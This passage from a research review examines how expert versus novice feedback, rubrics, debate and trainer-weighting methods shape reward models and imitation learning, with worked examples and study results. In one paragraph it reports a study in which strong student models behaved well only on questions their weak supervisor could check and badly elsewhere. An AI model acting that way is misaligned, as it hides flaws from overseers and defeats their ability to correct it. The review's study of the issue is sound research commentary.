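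Reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two hard tests of reward models, beating the previous best on each by about 10 points. The specialists may have helped, but the dataset was also more than four times the size of its predecessor, covered new kinds of questions, and used answers from different models. Wang and colleagues had no matching set of labels from non-specialists, so they couldn't separate these effects.

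The annotators' agreement also doesn't settle whether expertise improved the model. Weighted kappa was about the same for general questions (0.896) as for science and mathematics (0.894) and code (0.897). The researchers had also kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped pairs with large disagreements, which would raise kappa for any group.

AI companies have been paying for specialists. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring them to label data, despite having the strongest language models. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 data annotators and planned to cut back on generalists and increase its number of specialists tenfold. This hiring shows that the companies expect specialists to be useful, but it isn't evidence that their models improved. The companies may want specialists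 to write difficult questions and scoring guides as well as to label preferences.

### Scoring guides by physicians and by machines

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain. A language model scores each answer against the rubric, and the policy trains on those scores. An expert can therefore write down a judgment once and have it applied to thousands of answers during training.

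*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula suggests 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate, but the scoring guide requires a recommendation of about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A lay rater who checked only the arithmetic might approve an answer that recommended all 780.

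The same paper has the nearest thing to a controlled test of expert input. The researchers trained copies of one small language model on about 3,500 health questions, using different sources of feedback. They then tested the models on 1,000 other questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with scoring guides written by physicians:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
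| A mark from 1 to 10, without a guide | 23.9% |
| A mark from 1 to 10, based on a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written guides, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written guides | 34.8% |
| Machine-written guides, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

A model trained on physicians' guides scored 2.8 points higher than one trained on guides a machine wrote without help. When the machine had access to a reference answer, training on its guides gave slightly better results than training on the physicians'. Neither difference is large. What appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% elsewhere in the paper, so a difference of about a point may mean nothing. Physicians also wrote the guides used in the test, which should have favoured the model trained on physicians' guides.

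How the researchers used expert knowledge mattered more than who wrote the guide. The model that imitated experts' answers scored lowest, more than 14 points below the one trained on physicians' guides. Reference answers can contain expert knowledge, so the results from the best machine-written guides may mean that experts can contribute with less work, not that they are unnecessary.

When models write grading guides, they seem to have the most trouble specifying the right answer. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which compares guides for financial research, earlier automatic methods mentioned 47% to 95% of the points in experts' guides but often left out the correct values. The paper's own method included both the point and the value for 41% to 81% of the experts' criteria, depending on the benchmark. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best automatic method recovered only 53.8% of the human-written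 criteria, even though it started from broad criteria chosen by people. For one programming request that could not be fully met, the human guide required the answer to admit this. The machine-written guide checked for particular libraries, so it accepted a misleading answer and rejected an honest one.

Several groups have tried to train models with less work from physicians. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed physicians' guides into 29 reusable criteria, such as not inventing laboratory results. Models trained on the relevant criteria did about as well as those trained on guides that physicians wrote for each question, and better than those trained on machine-written guides. However, the Health-SCORE models' instructions also included the criteria, which may account for some of the benefit. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), clinicians corrected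 machine-drafted guides for 7,034 examples. The resulting model scored 33.4% on the hardest HealthBench questions, ahead of much larger models such as OpenAI's o3.

None of these studies gave experts and machines equal budgets. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of legal grading, concludes that it is still unknown whether expert review can bring machine-written guides up to standard at an acceptable cost.

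### Can a model outgrow its teacher?

If a capable model can work out what its trainers meant, expert labels might matter less. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They measured success by

share of gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

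If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. With an extra training term that reinforced its own confident answers, it recovered almost 80% of the gap.

This can happen because the strong model already knows a lot about the task from its earlier training. The labels mainly show it which of its abilities to use, and scattered errors don't form a pattern it could learn instead. But in the experiment closest to RLHF, which trained reward models on chatbot preferences, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

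A small model is also an imperfect substitute for a human novice. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because they learn from so much human text. Novices can also make consistent errors, such as preferring confident answers, which a strong model can learn as if they were part of the task.

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (2024), Yang, Shen and colleagues found another weakness when they gave strong student models two goals that could conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless. Some students behaved well on questions their weak teacher understood and badly on questions it did not. The problem grew as the gap in ability between teacher and student widened. A novice who checked only familiar questions would miss the bad behavior.

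### AI help for non-expert judges

Developers can also try to make lay raters better judges through debate, where two sides argue for opposite answers and the rater decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the human judges could not read. Judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

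The experts in these studies are people who have read the story. Several of them supplied the correct answers without a time limit, so 88% accuracy closes about 70% of the gap between an unaided judge and the readers. Both studies used the same collection of stories as Wen and colleagues, whose raters became less accurate after reading one-sided arguments. Having an opponent who can point out false claims may explain much of the difference. The software in the 2024 study, which marked the quotations that really came from the story, may also explain much of it.

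But these judges lacked information, not skill. Someone can learn what happened in a story from a quotation, but a lay person can't learn enough medicine from one to evaluate a treatment plan.

AI criticism has been useful in programming, where skill matters more. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find errors in code written by a chatbot. For naturally occurring errors, annotators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than the reviewers, although it sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. The study shows that AI can help people who already know how to program, but it doesn't show that AI can replace their skill.

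Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested such assistance on errors subtle enough to mislead. Neither debate study trained a model on the judges' improved verdicts, so it remains unknown whether a chatbot trained by assisted lay raters would match one trained by experts.

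## What is lost when a method treats all trainers alike?

A laboratory that trains an agent with feedback from many people usually expects all of them to make mistakes. It pools their labels, weights every trainer equally and relies on the large number of labels to cancel out the errors. If some trainers are experts, this may waste part of what they know. The size of any loss depends on how the software combines the labels and whether it can identify the experts.

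### One expert and three novices

Suppose four people judge whether a robot has folded a shirt properly. An expert is right 90% of the time, three novices are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the software takes a majority vote and breaks ties at random, the result is right only about 76% of the time. Asking the expert alone would be better, because the vote replaces a correct expert judgment with a wrong one in nearly 19% of all cases and corrects an expert's mistake in only about 4%.

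The best way to combine independent votes is to give each person a weight of

log[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the probability that this person is right. The expert's weight is 2.20 and the three novices have 1.22 between them, so the expert always prevails and the verdict is right 90% of the time. The novices' votes still show how sure the software should be. If all three agree with the expert, the verdict is 97% likely to be right, and if all three disagree, it is 73% likely. Six novices who all disagreed would outweigh the expert.

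A laboratory without an expert would need about 40 such novices to reach 90% by majority vote. With a crowd that large, equal weighting does little harm if the novices' errors are independent. It wastes the most expertise when a few novices vote alongside one expert. Hug-DRL's fading weight also discards expertise, because it reduces an expert's influence on the same schedule as a novice's.

### When consistency looks like importance

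A reward model has to learn which option is better and by how much. Using the same rationality parameter β for every trainer can make the estimated differences too large or too small, even with plenty of labels.

Suppose a novice with β = 0.5 compares a shirt with a straight collar (A) to one with a crooked collar (B), and the true reward gap is 2. An expert with β = 3 compares smooth sleeves (C) to slightly wrinkled ones (D), and the true gap is 1. In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of choosing the better option are β times the gap:

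| Comparison | Trainer | True gap | Better option chosen | Gap inferred with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B (collar) | Novice, β = 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 1 |
| C or D (sleeves) | Expert, β = 3 | 1 | 95% | 3 |

A method that treats all trainers alike mistakes an expert's consistency for a strong preference, so whatever the experts happen to label will seem more important than it is. Suppose a shirt's crooked collar matters more than its wrinkled sleeves, but the experts labeled the sleeves. The model can reverse that order, and a robot with time to fix only one fault would then smooth the sleeves and leave the collar crooked.

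If each trainer's β is known, the software can divide that trainer's log-odds by β to recover the true gaps of 2 and 1. If not, it can show both trainers the same pair. With C and D, the novice would choose correctly 62% of the time and the expert 95%, which are log-odds of 0.5 and 3. Since the gap is the same for both, the expert's β must be six times the novice's. This ratio doesn't give the exact value of either β, but it is enough to put the gaps in the right order.

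A known β can make a novice's mistakes useful. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, point out that someone who always picks the better option never shows how much better it is. The expert above chooses correctly 99.8% of the time for a gap of 2 and almost 100% for a gap of 4, so the software would need hundreds of labels to tell the two gaps apart. The novice chooses correctly 73% and 88% of the time, which makes the gaps much easier to distinguish. The expert is more informative when the gaps are small. For gaps of 0.1 and 0.3, the expert chooses correctly 57% and 71% of the time, and the novice 51% and 54%.

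Barnett and colleagues found that choosing the teacher whose answer would be most informative worked better than always asking the most rational one. But their method requires knowing each teacher's β, the measure of how rational they are, in advance. It also assumes that mistakes become rarer at the rate the model predicts as the gap in value between the options grows. If a novice makes mistakes for some other reason, such as misunderstanding the instructions, those mistakes provide no information about the size of the gap.

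### Knowing whom to ask

People are rarely expert at everything, so Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β depend on the question. Each of their four simulated teachers had a speciality, a region of the agent's possible behaviour where β was high, and β fell towards zero outside it. The teachers trained agents to balance a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged figure walk. The standard method, PEBBLE, sent each question to a random teacher, while a modified version sent it to the teacher with the highest β for that question.

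The researchers also varied how the software chose its questions. It could ask about pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, about pairs of similar behaviours, which were more likely to fall within one teacher's speciality, or about pairs that did well on both counts. The table shows the average reward over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Teacher | Questions | Balancing a pole | Walking |
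|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | Models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Similar behaviours | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Both | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

On the walking task, sending each question to the right teacher more than tripled the reward compared with assigning teachers at random, a difference far too large to be due to chance. On the balancing task, results varied so much between runs that a t-test on these figures gives p ≈ 0.13. Random assignment is also a weak baseline, because it sent most questions to teachers who knew little about them.

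The software in this experiment read each teacher's β directly from the simulation. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this is impossible with real people, whose expertise is hidden. Their results therefore suggest how much a method could gain by knowing who the experts are, but not how to identify them. To do that, the researchers suggest looking at how much a person's answers vary between similar questions.

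In *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), software that recommended conferences earned more reward when it could choose which teacher to ask than when it got one at random. With random teachers, it tried every option about equally often and typically failed to identify the best one.

### How agreement can reveal expertise

If several trainers answer the same questions, software can estimate their reliability without knowing any of the right answers. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, built a system in which trainers say whether an agent's last action was the best one. The software's trust in each trainer, an estimate of how often they are right, works out as

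trust = (r + 1) / (r + w + 2)

Here r is the accumulated evidence that the trainer is right and w the evidence that they are wrong. Both start at zero, so every trainer begins with a trust of 50%.

Suppose two trainers approve of an action and one does not. At first the software adds up the trust on each side, which gives the approving side two thirds of the total and the dissenter one third. It accepts the majority's verdict with a confidence of one third, the difference between the two shares. It then adds one third to r for each trainer in the majority and to w for the dissenter. Trust in each majority trainer rises to 57%, and trust in the dissenter falls to 43%.

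Trainers who often side with a confident majority gain trust over many questions. As evidence accumulates, the software also shifts gradually from adding up trust to a Bayesian calculation, equivalent to the log[p / (1 − p)] weighting above. The gradual shift matters because early estimates of trust are unreliable, and the Bayesian calculation is more sensitive to errors in them.

Guo and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 yes-or-no questions with 50 simulated trainers, about five of whom answered each question. The system was more accurate than majority voting in almost every condition, and its advantage grew as the trainers differed more in reliability. Voting was slightly better when all the trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time, because there were no real differences between them and trying to estimate some only added errors.

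In a second test, five simulated trainers who were right 70% of the time on average taught an agent to cross a grid. The agent got about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% for an agent with a single trainer. The software returned to questions where its confidence was low, which worked better than asking again after every action and used roughly a tenth of the feedback.

### Estimating a demonstrator's skill

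Demonstrations are harder to compare, because two people rarely get into exactly the same situation. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed a method called ILEED that learns a policy and each person's skill at the same time. It assumes that demonstrator i chooses action a in situation s with probability

ρᵢ · π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ) / (number of possible actions)

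where π is the best policy and ρᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the demonstrator's expertise. If there are four actions and one is clearly best, someone with ρ = 0.8 takes it 85% of the time and someone with ρ = 0.2 takes it 40% of the time.

The data show who made each recording but not how skilled they are. The software starts with arbitrary values for the policy π and each person's skill ρ, then repeatedly adjusts them to make the recorded actions more likely. A person's ρ rises if the current policy predicts their actions well and falls if it predicts them badly. When ρ falls, the software treats more of that person's actions as random, so they have less influence on π. The improved policy then gives a better measure of everyone's skill. This can work because skilled people tend to act alike in similar situations, while random mistakes vary.

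ILEED can also estimate different levels of expertise for the same person in different situations. It represents each situation by the skills it requires and each person by the skills they have. In one simulation, three demonstrators were each good at one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 on average, while ILEED combined their strengths and scored 0.70. When all three demonstrators were perfect, they scored 0.94 and ILEED scored 0.89.

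Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. In a simulated obstacle-avoidance task where only one of ten demonstrators was competent, behaviour cloning scored 0.18 and ILEED scored 0.91.

The results with human demonstrations are less clear. ILEED's creators used the square-nut recordings from robomimic's six operators. The table compares ILEED's success rates with those that Mandlekar and colleagues had published for their policy with memory:

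| Demonstrations from | Policy with memory | ILEED | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 66.0% | 72.7% | 6.7 |
| Okay | 45.3% | 53.3% | 8.0 |
| Worse | 39.3% | 46.7% | 7.4 |
| Better and okay | 74.0% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
| Better and worse | 73.3% | 77.3% | 4.0 |
| Okay and worse | 55.3% | 59.3% | 4.0 |
| All six operators | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0 |

ILEED helped most when both operators had the same level of skill and not at all when all six were included. This suggests that its advantage here came mostly from something other than telling experts from novices, which should help most when the data mixes them. ILEED may, for example, be more tolerant of stray actions. However, the larger datasets may have left less room for improvement, and with three runs per dataset some of the gains could be chance. In the obstacle task, too, ILEED did much better than cloning (0.94 against 0.63) when all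 ten demonstrators were competent and there was almost nobody to filter out.

Chess provides better evidence that ILEED can detect human skill. The researchers sorted players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED the players' endgame moves, without the ratings or the rules. Its estimates of expertise ranked the groups correctly, although the top two were almost equal (0.9328 and 0.9329).

### Guessing who made each move

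*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) uses the differences between demonstrators more directly. Its method trains a classifier to predict who performed an action. Suppose 90% of Ana's actions are good and 10% of Ben's are, and they have recorded the same number of actions. A good action then has a 90% chance of being Ana's, and a bad one has a 10% chance. If the classifier assigns a high probability to an action being Ana's, the action is probably good.

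The software does not know the 90% and 10% at the start, so it works them out by repetition:

1. It assigns each demonstrator a random share of good actions.
2. It uses these shares to turn the classifier's guesses into a score for every action.
3. It counts how many of each person's actions score above 0.5 and takes that as their new share.
4. It repeats the scoring and counting, and starts again with new random shares if everyone ends up looking the same.

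The labels can come out reversed, with every good action labelled bad, because the classifier separates two kinds of action without determining which kind is better. Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check five actions, and swap all the labels if most of the five are wrong. Checking a single action worked about as well, so very little expert judgment can be enough to identify the better group among thousands of unlabelled actions.

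The agent then practises in its environment with the scores as rewards, while the software keeps refining them. In tests with six simulated demonstrators whose shares of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, the method estimated those shares almost exactly. A four-legged robot trained this way earned a reward of 6,085, compared with 1,428 for ILEED and 5,660 for another method that received only the good actions.

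The comparison favours the new method, because ILEED learns only from recordings and cannot practise. The simulated demonstrators also fitted the new method's assumptions exactly, because the researchers made them by mixing actions from one good policy and one bad one. Real novices each have their own bad habits, and many of their actions are neither good nor bad.

The method had more trouble when the demonstrators were similar. With shares between 5% and 15%, it overestimated everyone, and before the practice stage only 43% to 79% of the actions it labelled good were good. If all the demonstrators were equally skilled, knowing who performed an action would not help in judging its quality.

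### When most trainers share a bias

All these methods need a way to judge which trainers are right, and most rely on the majority. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the trainers do better than chance. If most trainers share a bias, the software learns to treat the expert's feedback as unreliable.

Suppose three novices judge shirts from an overhead camera and approve of a fold that is crumpled underneath, while an expert rejects it. Under MTIRL's rules, the expert's trust falls from 50% to 40% after the first such shirt and to 32% after the second, while the novices' rises to 68%. Once someone's trust is below 50%, the Bayesian calculation treats their vote as evidence for the opposite answer. The lower trust also reduces the expert's influence on every other question, including those where the novices have no bias. Equal voting would do less harm here. Cai and Li's filter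 for chatbot users has the same weakness.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies trainers who are consistently wrong. Its method, TriTrust, replaces β in the Boltzmann model with a number α for each trainer, which can be negative. For a gap of 1, a trainer with α = −2 picks the better option only 12% of the time, perhaps because they have mixed up the buttons. If the software reverses this trainer's labels, they are as informative as labels from someone who is right 88% of the time, so discarding them would waste information.

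The model gives the same predictions if every α and every reward changes sign, so we can't tell from the labels alone whether most trainers are right and a few are wrong, or the other way round. TriTrust assumes that reliable trainers outnumber reversed ones. In simulations where this was true, it found the right direction about 99% of the time.

Novices are more likely to judge most shirts correctly and share a bias about one kind than to be wrong about everything. A single number per person cannot represent this pattern. The expert check that Pan and colleagues use would not necessarily catch it either, because five checks can show whether all the labels are reversed but could easily miss an error that affects only crumpled folds. The laboratory would need trusted answers for each kind of question on which people might share a bias.

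### Disagreement that isn't error

Trainers can also disagree because they care about different things, in which case a method that treats disagreement as noise may throw away useful information. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, designed a reward model for such data. The name stands for "mixture of experts", a common neural-network design whose "experts" are parts of the network, not people. PrefMoE has four of them, and another part called a router decides how much each counts for a particular stretch of behaviour:

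reward = g₁·r₁ + g₂·r₂ + g₃·r₃ + g₄·r₄

The software doesn't use information about who gave each label, so it can't give a skilled annotator more weight. It can only keep conflicting standards apart instead of averaging them. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, for example, one part of the software seemed to specialise in stability and another in progress.

Agents trained with PrefMoE on labels from 100 crowdworkers averaged 84.3 on a set of movement tasks, compared with 77.4 for agents trained with a one-part version of the same model. The difference almost disappeared when the same number of labels came from ten people. Treating annotators alike therefore seems to hurt performance more when the annotators are more varied, even if none of them is an expert.

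Yuan and colleagues also tested a version of RIME, a method that ignores labels its reward models rate as implausible. They argue that this filter discards useful labels when people are consistent, since an implausible label may come from a close comparison that the model can't yet predict. This is the most direct argument that protecting an agent from bad trainers wastes feedback from good ones, but their data gives it little support. They write that the filter lowered scores on most of the three tasks with near-expert behaviour, but the filtered model scored at least as high as a similar unfiltered one on all three. On five robot-arm tasks, it did slightly worse on three and better on two, and the averages were almost identical (62.5% and 62.7%).

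The filter did help when labels were bad. When the researchers reversed a further 30% of the labels, the filtered model's score fell by about 7 points, compared with about 20 for the one-part model without a filter.

There is stronger evidence against keeping only the labels on which people agree. In Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, 50 crowdworkers judged each of 200 pairs of video clips of a simulated two-legged figure. The researchers trained agents on 100 of these pairs, choosing them in different ways. A score of 1 matches an agent that learned from the true reward:

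| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Choosing pairs at random worked better than choosing pairs with high agreement for standing and walking, and about as well for running. Pairs on which everyone agrees may be mostly obvious ones, from which the reward model learns little about finer differences, where an expert's judgment should be most valuable.

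### Letting experts say more

Even with perfect weights, a preference label lets an expert say only which of two clips is better. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for comparing groups of clips instead. It arranges clips of an agent's behaviour in a circular chart, with similar ones together. The user can explore the chart, pick two groups, move any clips that don't belong, and say which group is better. If the groups contain four and six clips, the software turns this one judgment into six preference labels.

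Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning trained the hopping robot with this interface and with ordinary pairs, for 21 minutes each:

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the trained agent | 648 | 1,043 |
| Wrong labels | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Sessions with the better agent | 3 | 7 |

People also gave 86.7% more labels with groups, but they found the group interface more mentally demanding. Seven wins out of ten could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.34 on a simple sign test), and the researchers do not claim a significant difference in reward.

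A simulation suggests that the freedom to choose comparisons matters more than the grouping. With the same number of labels for every method, groups chosen by the software did worse than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated user did best, though their lead over pairs was not quite significant (p = 0.078). The simulated user could see the true rewards and chose comparisons that covered the whole range from bad to good. Real users may judge less accurately and choose comparisons less sensibly.

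No novices took part, so the study can't show whether experts benefit more than other people. They might, because choosing informative comparisons takes some understanding of how the agent learns. Kompatscher and colleagues warn that the interface also lets a careless user produce more bad labels, since one wrong judgment about two groups creates several of them. The participants were experts in reinforcement learning, not in hopping, and the instructions told them exactly which movements to prefer. A doctor or a craftsman with knowledge that is hard to put into words might use the extra freedom differently.

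### How closely simulated trainers resemble people

Much of the evidence about estimating expertise comes from simulated trainers. Metcalf and colleagues tested how realistic these trainers are by training agents on two sets of labels, one from the majority vote of the crowdworkers and one from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. This program is the simulated trainer that researchers use most often, and it is in effect an expert with perfect judgment.

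The table shows how often the two sources agreed in the first round of labelling, and how good the agents were after that round and after the tenth and last:

| Task | Labels that matched | After first round, people | After first round, program | After last round, people | After last round, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
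| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

At first, people trained better agents than the program did, even though they often disagreed with the true reward. Metcalf and colleagues suggest this is because people could call a tie. When two clips both show a figure flailing on the ground, a person may see no real difference, while the program still picks a winner. Ranking such small differences, even correctly, can therefore be a poor way to train an agent early on.

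By the end, the program's agents were better on all three tasks, and much better at standing. People seemed less able to guide an agent once its behaviour was close to the goal. Expertise may matter more as an agent improves. If so, spreading experts' time evenly over training would be wasteful. But the human labels for each task came from a single series of rounds, and the majority vote of 50 people is much steadier than one novice's judgment. The experiment did not include human experts, who might also have struggled to see the last small differences in a short clip.

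Methods that work with simulated trainers may also fail with crowds. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), several reward-learning methods did well with a perfect simulated trainer, and letting the software choose its questions usually helped. With real crowdsourced labels, none of the methods predicted people's choices well, and the software's choice of questions was no better than random. The paper attributes this to conflicting preferences within the crowd, which a model of a single trainer cannot capture.

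The Expertise Problem, MTIRL, TriTrust and the November 2026 method all used simulated trainers in their main tests. Most of these trainers made random errors or gave consistently reversed feedback, and none had the mixture of good judgment and shared blind spots that a group of human novices might have. A more convincing test would use feedback from real experts and novices and check whether the software could distinguish them without being told who was who. MultiPref could be used for this test because it has labels from both groups.

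## What goes wrong when a method expects more skill than the trainer has?

A method that expects more skill than its trainer has can treat as certain things the trainer never meant to convey. Expecting too little skill wastes some of what expert trainers know.

### A walk past the grass

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies what happens when a robot misjudges whether a person is trying to teach it. A literal human just tries to do the task well, and a literal robot assumes it is watching one. A pedagogic human chooses the actions that reveal the most about the goal to a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes it is watching a pedagogic human.

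In their main example, a robot has to work out whether people may walk on some grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed and starts with even odds on the grass. Both routes are equally good, so a literal human who may use the grass takes the pavement half the time. If the grass is forbidden, everyone takes the pavement. When a literal robot sees someone on the pavement, it calculates

P(grass allowed | pavement) = (½ · ½) / (½ · ½ + ½ · 1) = 1/3

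A pedagogic human who may use the grass always walks on it, to show that it is allowed. A pedagogic robot assumes the human is teaching this way, so when it sees someone on the pavement, it gives "grass allowed" a probability of 0. This is correct if the walker was teaching, and the literal robot is then too cautious. But if the walker just happened to take the pavement, the grass may still be allowed, and the pedagogic robot has ruled that out.

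The cost of this certainty depends on what the robot does next. Suppose it delivers parcels. Crossing the grass saves 4 minutes if it is allowed and costs the equivalent of 10 if it is not, while asking the owner takes 1 minute. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot does best to ask, which saves ⅓ · 4 − 1 = ⅓ of a minute on average. The pedagogic robot sees no reason to ask and stays on the pavement. After seeing someone on the grass, both robots cross it. The table shows the average number of minutes saved:

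| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.50 | 2.00 |

### A proof in three steps

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs always come in the same order, although some may tie. Let H0 and H1 be the literal and pedagogic humans, R0 and R1 the literal and pedagogic robots, and U the payoff that a human and a robot share. Then

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

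1. R1 is the best possible response to H1, so R0 cannot do better with H1 than R1 does.
2. H1's teaching improves on H0's behaviour when the learner is R0, or at least does no harm.
3. R0 is the best possible response to H0, so R1 cannot do better with H0 than R0 does.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

The proof assumes that the human and the robot have the same goal, and that each robot responds perfectly to the kind of human it was designed for. Most importantly, it assumes that teaching helps a literal robot. The teaching doesn't have to be perfect, but well-meant teaching can backfire, as it did when people praised a bowl to suggest that Sophie pick it up. If teaching makes the robot do worse, the second step fails and the proof doesn't show which of the two mismatches is worse.

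Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice. This is true in the worst case, where the literal robot saves 1.25 minutes in the parcel example and the pedagogic robot saves 1.00. But the theorem does not show that the literal robot loses less when its assumption is wrong. In the same example, treating a teacher as a literal human loses half a minute, while treating a literal human as a teacher loses a quarter of a minute. The pedagogic robot therefore does better on average if more than a third of people teach.

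### Testing the theorem on sixty people

The theorem describes ideal humans and robots, so Milli and Dragan also tested it on paths taken by real people. In Ho and colleagues' *Showing versus Doing*, sixty people had crossed coloured tiles, either just to earn points or to teach. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points, which gives eight possible sets of rules. The robots had to infer the right set from a person's path.

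As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The pedagogic robot should have had the advantage with people who were teaching, but the literal robot did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Assuming that people were teaching therefore gave the pedagogic robot no visible benefit, even though its model of teachers used settings chosen to match human demonstrations.

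One reason may be that many people did not teach in the way the model expected. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people who were teaching, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who were just playing. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% of people followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

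Differences between people lowered the robot's accuracy more than partial teaching did. The pedagogic robot was still right 97% of the time when every simulated person made half of their moves in each style, but its accuracy again fell to 90% when the mixture varied from person to person as much as it did in the real group.

Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would have beaten the literal one. Real people must also have differed from the models in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

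### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not improve its inferences. They used the mixture of styles, which predicted people's moves much better than either pure model.

They use a small table of invented data to explain how this can happen. The same numbers could describe a robot in a kitchen that sees one action from each of nine people and has to guess whether they want tea or coffee:

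| | Opens tea tin | Fills kettle | Opens coffee jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People who want coffee | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, tea | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, coffee | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, coffee | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly and assigns these nine actions four times the probability that Model 2 does. But the robot has to infer the goal from the action. The tin and the jar reveal the goal under both models, so only the three people with kettles matter.

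If the robot starts with even odds, Model 1 makes tea and coffee equally likely when someone fills the kettle. The probability it gives to all three true goals is (1/2)³ = 1/8. Model 2 makes coffee twice as likely as tea, and two of the three people did want coffee, so its figure is 2/3 · 2/3 · 1/3 = 4/27, which is higher. (The paper prints 8/81, a slip that would reverse the result.)

Model 2 succeeded by coincidence. Both models assume that tea and coffee are equally popular, but six of the nine people wanted coffee, and Model 2's error offset that wrong assumption. If the robot had started with the right odds, Model 1's inferences would have been better.

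A model of trainers can get better at predicting things people do regardless of their goal, such as hesitating or walking in loops, without getting better at identifying the goal. A developer should therefore check whether the model can recover goals that are already known, as well as how well it predicts behaviour.

### People who cannot get their message across

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

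Suppose the person wants shape A and places a block at the side. A literal robot that gave shape A a probability of b beforehand now gives it

2b / (1 + b)

The grass example follows the same formula, with "grass forbidden" in place of shape A. If b is 0.2, the new probability is only 1/3, so the robot still treats shape B as more likely and puts the last block on top. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have put the last one at the side, completing shape B in both cases.

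A pedagogic robot assumes that someone who wanted shape B would have placed the top block, so it takes a side block as a request for shape A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this inference works from any starting probability between 0 and 1 if people choose almost perfectly. In this kind of task, the person loses nothing by signaling this way.

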